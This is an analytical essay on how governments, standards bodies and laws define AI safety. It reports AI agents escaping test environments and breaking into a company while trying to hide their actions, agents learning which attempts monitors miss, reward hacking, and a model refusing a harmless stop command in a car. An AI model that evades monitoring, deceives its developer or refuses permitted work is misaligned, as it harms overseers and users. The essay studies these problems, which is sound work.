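The mandate did change for bias. The government's best-equipped testers are no longer responsible for checking whether, for example, a frontier model gives worse advice to one ethnic group. Kyle wrote in his letter that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes responsible adoption across the economy. He did not say that anyone would test the most advanced models for bias, as the 2023 plan had intended.

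The British institute mainly relabeled its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it dropped bias from its mandate. "Security" in its title seems to mean the risks that a national-security official would take seriously, whatever causes them. Neither of the standard distinctions between safety and security explains this result. If security meant protection from deliberate harm, the institute should have dropped loss of control along with bias, because neither requires an attacker. If it meant protecting AI systems from their environment, it would not include testing whether those systems help with biological weapons.

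The American change looks much more like a new mandate. It adds duties to promote American industry and resist foreign regulation, which are new kinds of work. The statement's list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as", so it does not strictly exclude loss of control. Backdoor tests might also sometimes reveal a misaligned model, but the statement directs those tests at adversaries' systems.

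Both governments wanted to distance their testers from arguments about speech. Kyle said that the scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias", and Lutnick attacked censorship. These remarks suggest that both men thought "safety" had come to imply policing opinion, as critics of trust and safety had said for years. The texts do not prove that this was why the institutes dropped the word. Kyle's stated reasons were national security and what the public expected of such an institute.

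### The institutes in late 2026

The British institute has gained influence, but it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this access has been under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation.

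The AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the centre of government. A page on the government's website now places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, although its own site still lists it under the science department. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the mission statement mentions neither safety nor security except in the institute's name.

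In 2026, the American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* adds that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

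Its director, Chris Fall, resigned that July after three months in the post, as TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reports. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre.

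By November, the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Both headlines still use the term "AI safety", more than a year after the government dropped the word. The end of publication probably matters more than the name change, because outsiders can no longer check what the centre tests or how well.

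### The dispute with cybersecurity specialists

In the autumn of 2026, the AI safety and cybersecurity communities quarreled openly over the boundary between safety and security. Booth's TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026) describes them clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners interpreted that summer's escapes by AI agents. The safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly and become capable of more damage. Cybersecurity practitioners largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions and did not think the incidents showed a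 new level of hacking ability.

Some practitioners also think that policymakers are listening to the wrong people. In September 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others briefed US senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. The objection is fair, because AI agents had broken into a company weeks before the briefing.

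Lee's argument against the predictions of doom is weaker. Hinton had said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable", and Lee replies that nobody who says such things is cashing in their retirement savings. But someone who believes this still has good reason to keep their savings, because they think there is a 90 per cent chance they will need them.

The two sides also disagree about safeguards. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that stopping AI models from helping with hacking makes people less safe. Saxe's reasoning is that defenders stand to gain more than attackers from the same model, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.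 Saxe would make powerful hacking abilities widely available in AI companies' own models and watch for abuse.

The British institute's tests support one of Saxe's premises. Recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But if a company gave a new model to the maintainers of important software first, they might have time to repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Saxe's case for giving defenders capable models is therefore stronger than his case for wide release, which gives attackers the model on the same day, even if monitoring catches some of them.

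Some people in security see no conflict. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), by Lisa Thee, presents cybersecurity as a model for making AI safety enforceable by defining lines a system must not cross, testing whether it crosses them and proving compliance. Ellis thinks AI makes security work faster and more urgent but does not change its fundamentals.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the camps. They agree with practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they deny that thirty-year-old techniques are enough for AI agents. They consider "AI control", the work of containing and monitoring agents that may not behave as intended, an unsolved research problem. They would put additional funding into control before alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do.

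A simple calculation shows why the choice between control and alignment is partly a false one:

escapes = attempts × share of attempts that the defences miss

If a company's agents make 1,000 attempts a year to leave their test environment and the defences miss 1 per cent of them, ten succeed. Halving the attempts through better alignment, or halving the miss rate through better control, would reduce that to five. Doing both would reduce it to two or three.

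The formula treats the two numbers as independent, and the camps disagree mainly about that assumption. Many practitioners expect the share of misses to fall once companies take ordinary precautions, because so many of the failures were elementary. Safety researchers fear that more capable agents will learn which attempts the monitors overlook. In that case, the company could record fewer attempts each year while more of them succeeded.

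## How have AI standards combined the senses?

Standards committees have mostly kept the engineering sense of safety and fitted parts of the alignment and security senses into it. The committees started with the engineering sense because carmakers and chemical plants already have to meet safety standards. When they buy a learned component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data, their engineers need to know whether it can meet those standards too. The moderation sense hardly appears in the AI standards, which matters once a carmaker puts a chatbot's language model in charge of a vehicle.

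### Safety as one property among several

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. Its definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness. By this definition, a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

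The definition's list of harms is nearly the same as the one in ISO/IEC's guide for standards writers, but it omits the word "tolerable". Read literally, the definition would make every car unsafe, since driving always carries some risk to life. NIST's framework does not set a tolerable level of risk either, and leaves that to each organisation. The definition also does not specify what causes the danger, so a model that helps a terrorist with a pathogen could count as unsafe even if it was working normally.

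NIST lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with separate entries for security, privacy and fairness. A program that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity therefore fails on fairness, and people can address bias without calling it a safety problem. Britain's AI institute had no such list when it dropped bias from its mandate.

### AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is much closer to traditional engineering. SC 42, JTC 1's subcommittee on AI, produced it and took its definitions of safety, harm, hazard and functional safety from IEC 61508.

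SC 42 changed one detail, the basis for tolerable risk. The guide for standards writers uses society's current values, whereas TR 5469 uses "the current state of the art". Under that wording, a learned braking system as good as any rival might count as tolerable even if the public didn't want such systems on the road. The change may just be loose drafting, because the subcommittee elsewhere refers to the usual principles for accepting risk.

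TR 5469 covers three uses of AI, which the pressure vessel from the chapter on engineering can illustrate:

1. AI works inside the safety function. A trained model reads the sensors and decides when to open the relief route.
2. A conventional safety function protects against equipment that AI controls. A trained model runs the process, and an ordinary pressure switch opens the relief route if the pressure gets too high.
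3. Engineers use AI to develop the safety function, for example to help design the relief system.

The ordinary switch is the easiest of these to justify, because engineers can calculate its failure rate without understanding the model. But the model affects how reliable the switch must be. When the pressure reached bursting point once a decade, the safety function could fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000. If a trained controller lets the pressure reach that point once a year, the limit becomes 1 in 20,000, and the switch needs SIL 4 instead of SIL 3.

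The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts the text of TR 5469 unchanged and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. Class II needs extra methods of checking. For Class III, SC 42 knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models, which include the language models behind chatbots, are likely to be in Class II or III.

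SC 42 also borrowed from alignment research. TR 5469 discusses reward hacking and safe exploration, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In TR 5469's example of reward hacking, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows the same people around and may miss a critical event elsewhere. One defence it suggests is an independent system that checks whether the rewards were deserved. SC 42 treats reward hacking as another way for equipment to become dangerous, and by harm it still means injury or damage.

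The subcommittee treats attacks similarly. It describes stickers that make a vision system misread an object, but it considers only how such attacks affect functional safety and leaves the control of malicious action to security standards.

The meaning of "bias" also varies. AI ethicists generally use the word for unfair treatment of a group, while TR 5469 mostly uses it for data that over-represent some situations, such as a set of road photos with too little snow. Both meanings apply if a car's cameras often miss pedestrians with dark skin because the training photos showed few of them, which is discriminatory and creates a risk of injury.

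TR 5469 only gives information, so nobody can comply with it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, keeps the title but is numbered TS 22440 and has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC gave the work to a joint group from SC 42 and SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee for functional safety. In Germany, a functional safety committee is responsible for the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The requirements are meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards.

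The series still appears unfinished. The latest recorded stage is a committee draft of the examples, on which comments closed on 11 April 2026.

### "Value alignment" in a car standard

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, comes from SC 32, ISO's subcommittee for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate for the situation. SC 32 takes its AI terms from SC 42's vocabulary unless they conflict with safety terms, in which case it uses the safety terms. This simple rule helps prevent equivocation, and other committees could copy it.

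The specification also includes "value alignment". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". Values and intent can conflict. For example, a driver who is late for a train may want the car to speed past a school. It is also unclear whether the driver's or the manufacturer's intent counts.

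Khlaaf would object to the term, but SC 32 doesn't treat a system as safe just because it does what its makers intend, which is the mistake she warns about. The aim in ISO/PAS 8800 is still the absence of unreasonable risk, and engineers analyse the hazards separately for the whole vehicle. Value alignment is one of several ways to reduce the risks they find.

In ISO's draft of August 2024, "alignment of intention" took up less than a page in an annex, and Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it in the final version. The suggested methods include adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification and reward modelling. Chatbot developers use similar methods, such as specifying values in a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

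SC 32 may say more if it revises the specification. ISO has listed the specification as due for revision since 10 February 2026, but two preliminary revision projects are marked as abandoned.

| Document | Written by | Taken from engineering | Treatment of the other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 5723, as used by NIST | JTC 1 (information technology) | List of harms, without "tolerable" | NIST lists security and fairness as separate properties |
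| TR 5469 | SC 42 (AI) | Definitions and methods of functional safety | Adds reward hacking, safe exploration and malicious inputs |
| TS 22440 (draft) | SC 42 with SC 65A (functional safety) | Works alongside functional safety standards | Adds security threats that affect safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | SC 32 (vehicle electronics) | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Adds value alignment |

### Why the usual method strains

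Verification under IEC 61508 depends on written requirements, but a learned component has no complete specification to check against. TR 5469 explains that the developers' choices of training data and of a formula that scores the model's errors replace the specification.

Repairs are also harder. In ordinary software, engineers usually design protections not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. If a pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs and engineers add photos of wheelchairs to its training data, they may also change how well it detects cyclists, so they have to test both again.

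Khlaaf rejects hardware techniques that assume random failures, because learned models, like other software, fail systematically. Developers can still measure a model's failure rate on a set of test cases, but that rate depends on which conditions the test cases include.

Suppose that a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in daylight and 1 in 100 on rainy nights. If 1 per cent of the test cases are rainy nights, the overall rate is:

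(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002

That is 1 in 5,000. In a city where 30 per cent of encounters happen on rainy nights, the same detector misses about 1 in 330, or 15 times as many. Heat and corrosion also change a valve's failure rate, but engineers mostly know which conditions affect valves. With a learned model, they may discover an important condition only after an accident.

The usual remedy is to limit where the system operates. Khlaaf recommends an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and argues that general-purpose models are so hard to assess because they lack one. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) adds that manufacturers must keep checking during use that the assumptions behind the training data still hold.

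ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fully solve the problem of failure rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the specification assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. This step is one of the hardest, and engineers have not done it for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions while a driver stands by.

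The ISO 26262 grades can also hide risks from learned components. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Accidental activation got a grade below A under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. But even if no part malfunctions, a perception model might misclassify a road as suitable, and the feature could then prompt drivers to let go when they should be steering. An analysis under ISO 21448 identified this as a potentially unsafe scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk was too high without measuring it, so they show how the grade could mislead people but not how often it does.

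Engineers can guard against dangerous errors in some learned components by surrounding them with simpler safeguards. Skoglund and colleagues describe a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A bad estimate could lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a runaway rise in temperature. A conventional monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the model's output if the battery approaches a dangerous state. This works because those two measurements are enough to detect the danger. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, the model has to meet some of the safety requirements itself.

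A carmaker can normally require a supplier to document its data, design choices and tests. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker that uses another company's general-purpose language model controls neither the model's data nor its training, and has limited access to technical details. If the model runs on a remote server, ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover its development, although ISO does cover how it interacts with the car.

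The carmaker can write a system prompt, but that relies on the model to follow it. The carmaker may also be able to train the model further on driving commands, though researchers have found that further training on seemingly harmless data can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins, Habli and Littler of the University of York and Palin of Jaguar Land Rover tested what happens when a language model interprets a driver's commands. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program in which OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text, a language model chooses an action, and a script carries it out. They made small changes to make it work with different models, and ran it in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from real traffic.

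The researchers compared four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (Talk2Drive's default), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, a person spoke the same 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The models kept no memory of earlier runs. The researchers recorded the delay and compared each chosen action with the output of a simple keyword-matching rule.

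The distances in the table assume a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Model | Average response | Distance travelled | Longest response | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 25 metres | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 43 metres | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 51 metres | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 (60%) |
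| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (model only) | 243 metres | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The delays are the study's clearest result. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car would travel 25 metres on average before even the fastest model responded, and nearly one and a half kilometres during Gemini 3 Flash's longest response. Such delays might be acceptable for choosing a parking space, but not for steering. Gemini 3 Flash works through intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, which often improves its answers but takes time. The researchers gave up on testing Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was even slower.

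The agreement rates are much harder to interpret, because the keyword rule was often a poor guide. When the driver said "Please speed up", the rule and all four models selected a move into the left lane. That counted as agreement, though accelerating might have been better. Feakins and colleagues state that the rates measure consistency, not correctness.

The models also didn't receive identical text, because each run used live speech. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", Whisper gave Claude an empty message, and Claude moved left. Feakins and colleagues discuss mistakes in choosing actions under value alignment, but an action based on an empty message is weak evidence about a model's values. An engineer would want the car to detect the empty message and ask for the instruction again.

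### When a refusal becomes a hazard

At a junction, the driver said "Stop here please." GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The three newer models chose to stop.

This reply does no obvious harm in the moderation sense. It would pass a test for forbidden text, since the model wrote nothing hateful or dangerous. A good trust-and-safety team would still class it as an over-refusal, but a chatbot's user usually loses only the few seconds it takes to rephrase the request.

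In the engineering sense, the same sentence is a missing stop command, which is the first kind of failure that engineers look for when they use Leveson's method. A chatbot that refuses does nothing, which is normally safe, but if the model refuses in a moving car, the car keeps moving, possibly towards the person the driver wanted to avoid. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers 14 metres every second.

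The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The only refusal came from a 2023 model, and nobody has established why it refused. It might have misapplied its training to decline harmful requests, or failed to understand its role in the car. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that 30 commands are too few for general conclusions. They report no refusals by the newer models, but even 90 commands without a refusal would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 3 per cent.

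A much lower rate could still be too high. Suppose a model refuses only 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, which would be excellent for a chatbot, and a driver asks the car to stop ten times an hour. The car would refuse to stop once every 100 hours on average. IEC 61508's lowest grade for functions in frequent use, SIL 1, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most refusals would do no damage, because the driver could press the brake pedal. But even if only 1 refusal in 100 was dangerous, there would be a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, which is ten times the SIL 1 limit.

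The keyword rule may offer a solution, since it produced the correct decision to stop at the junction. A carmaker could let a small conventional program handle the word "stop" and leave parking preferences to the language model. This would be a version of TR 5469's approach of putting a conventional safety function around AI. The program would need limits, because it might brake when a passenger said "don't stop here", and stopping suddenly on a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on.

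## What do laws count as a safety problem?

Companies can often choose whether to follow a standard, but legal definitions determine who must test a product, report an accident or pay a fine. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States define longer phrases, such as "safety component" or "critical safety incident", rather than "safety" by itself, and attach duties to those phrases.

### Safety and fundamental rights in the EU

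The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers the widest range of harms. Its definition of risk, in Article 3, comes from engineering. But the Act protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. For example, a program that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity violates their right to freedom from discrimination.

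The Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI inside a regulated product, such as a lift, is high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an independent assessment. In 2024 the Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. The EU made this change because companies could not tell from the old wording whether their systems were safety components, and because too many systems might be classified as high-risk.

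Suppose a lift has three trained models. One stops the doors from closing on passengers, so it is a safety component. Another predicts which floor people will want next and is not a safety component. The third smooths the braking for comfort, but if it fails, the lift might stop between floors or hit the bottom of the shaft. It still counts as a safety component because the EU kept the part of the definition about dangerous failures. The amendment narrows the category less than its explanation suggests, and a manufacturer can't escape the duties just by describing a dangerous component as a comfort feature.

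The same regulation also uses "safety" in the moderation sense. It bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". The examples include refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection, all familiar to trust-and-safety teams. The measures must "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned images, but the regulation sets no failure rate like the ones in IEC 61508.

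The Act's "serious incident" is broader than an engineer's accident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The biased hiring program could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days.

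Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts. The EU amended the Act partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones must manage "systemic risk", which includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Safety and security are separate items in this list, but the EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 combines them again in a chapter called *Safety and Security*. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear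 weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. So "safety" in the chapter's title is much closer to the alignment and security senses than to the engineering sense.

### Harmful content in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 uses "safety" in the moderation sense. It covers search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content, and it counts both psychological and physical harm. Providers have to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it swiftly once they know about it. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also stop them from encountering pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even if it is legal for adults. Both sets of duties took effect in 2025, and Ofcom enforces them.

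The duties mostly cover a service's systems and processes, so a single harmful post doesn't put it in breach. Like Facebook's prevalence figure, they concern how well the service controls harmful content overall.

The Act fits chatbots poorly. It can cover a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its answers, but may not cover one that only talks privately with a single user. As Rough explains, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content. As of mid-October 2026, the government had neither used this power nor introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 for companies developing the most powerful models. British law therefore has detailed duties for safety in the moderation sense but none specifically for safety in the alignment sense.

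### A model could pass one test and fail the other

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to a small number of very large models. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by certain cyberattacks or by a model acting with little human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

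SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The theft of a model could have qualified, as could a model acting on its own without a user's request. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, even if it hurt nobody.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares SB 1047 with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles that the White House published in 2022. Wang reads the Blueprint's first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", to mean keeping risks, including discrimination, within an acceptable threshold under normal operating conditions. Wang concludes that a model could be safe under SB 1047 but fail this principle, or follow the Blueprint and still cause critical harm.

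For example, suppose employers use a large model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. This would not cause mass casualties, so the model could satisfy SB 1047 while failing the Blueprint. Another model might treat every applicant fairly and pass an independent audit but still give expert help with a pathogen to a terrorist, which is the kind of risk SB 1047 addresses.

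The hiring example supports Wang's argument better than the pathogen example does, because the Blueprint also asks developers to protect people from unintended but foreseeable uses, and weapons developers are by now a foreseeable group of users. Even the hiring example is not clear-cut, since the Blueprint has a separate principle on algorithmic discrimination and might treat the model as unfair instead of unsafe. Wang is still right that the two documents focus on different harms, so a company that says its model is "safe" under one has not shown that it meets the other.

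### "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a replacement, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

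SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Engineers count the same kinds of harm, but the listed causes are concerns from security and alignment. The definition doesn't cover hate speech or other content moderation categories.

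SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk ignores how often small accidents happen. Suppose one kind of failure injures 1,000 people a year, one per incident, and another injures 60 people in a single incident every 20 years, an average of three a year. Engineers would normally give priority to the frequent failure, but only the rare one can meet the definition. Legislators could reasonably reply that courts and product regulators already deal with frequent small accidents.

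SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

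Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the definition's item on deception covers near misses, in which nobody has been hurt yet.

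New York narrowed its law in a similar way. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) originally defined "safety incident" broadly, much as SB 1047 did, and banned companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2026 the state dropped the ban and adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

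However, the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, and New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. The State of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers had opened by mid-November. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

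### One teenager or fifty people

Two weeks after approving SB 53, Newsom approved SB 243, the State of California's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those used only for tasks such as customer service.

According to a 2026 bill analysis for the California State Assembly, existing law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000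 per violation.

SB 243 protects users from harmful content, so it belongs to the moderation sense of "safety". But its duties don't depend on that word, which appears in them only in the name of California's Health and Safety Code. What an operator must do is much clearer than it would be under a duty to "ensure that chatbots are safe".

From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. A chatbot that made 5,000 referrals could still have missed thousands of users who needed one, because the count doesn't include them.

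### Four events under six laws

The following table applies the six laws to four invented events. SB 1047 is included for comparison, although it never took effect.

1. A companion chatbot built on a frontier model encourages a 15-year-old to self-harm, and she needs hospital treatment.
2. A warehouse robot with a small trained model as its safety component crushes a worker's hand.
3. A thief copies the weights of a frontier model that is already on sale, but nobody has been hurt so far.
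4. During a test, an agent built on an unreleased frontier model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

| Law | Chatbot and teenager | Robot and worker | Stolen weights | Agent in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident; the model's developer may have to report it | Serious incident, but the high-risk reporting duty has not started | Outside the Act's definition; signatories of the code report serious breaches within five days | Unclear, because the model is unreleased |
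| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the Act covers the service; protect children from such content | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | No | Only if death or injury results; report within 15 days | Only if it meets the test for deception; report within 15 days |
| California SB 243 | Yes; prevent such content and refer the user to a crisis service | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | No | Only if death or injury results; report within 72 hours | Only if it meets the test for deception; report within 72 hours |
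| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | Yes, if it raised the risk of critical harm; report within 72 hours | Yes, if it raised the risk of critical harm; report within 72 hours |

The law covers the injured worker better than the table suggests, because older laws on machinery and workplaces apply even if an AI law leaves the accident out. American employers, for instance, already have to report amputations and injuries that put a worker in hospital.

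The teenager's case is uncertain under SB 53 because the law does not define "loss of control". If the developer had trained the model never to encourage self-harm, a lawyer could argue that the developer lost control of it and that an injury followed. The developer would reply that the phrase means something like an agent escaping human supervision. The rest of the law supports the developer's reading, but a company has 15 days to decide whether to file a report.

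The stolen weights show the largest gap. If a gang used the model six months later to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the theft would become a critical safety incident, but the developer might have no way of knowing that the gang had used its model. SB 53 counts intangible property, so weights worth $2 billion would exceed its limit for damage, but the theft still wouldn't qualify as a catastrophic risk because a human took the weights and the definition requires the model itself to do something.

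The agent's attack resembles the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. So only the item on deception might apply, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. The exemption for tests might not cover them, since a test of hacking ability is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception. But the agents would also have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

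Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. The definition's limits therefore worry more than just the people who wanted a stricter law from the start.

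### Why legislators like a broad word

A broad word can bring together people who disagree about which harms matter most. Wang gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety seemed to include civil rights, disruption to jobs and protection against biological weapons. A trade union and a biosecurity expert could both support the order for different reasons. (Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that different communities can share without agreeing on a definition.)

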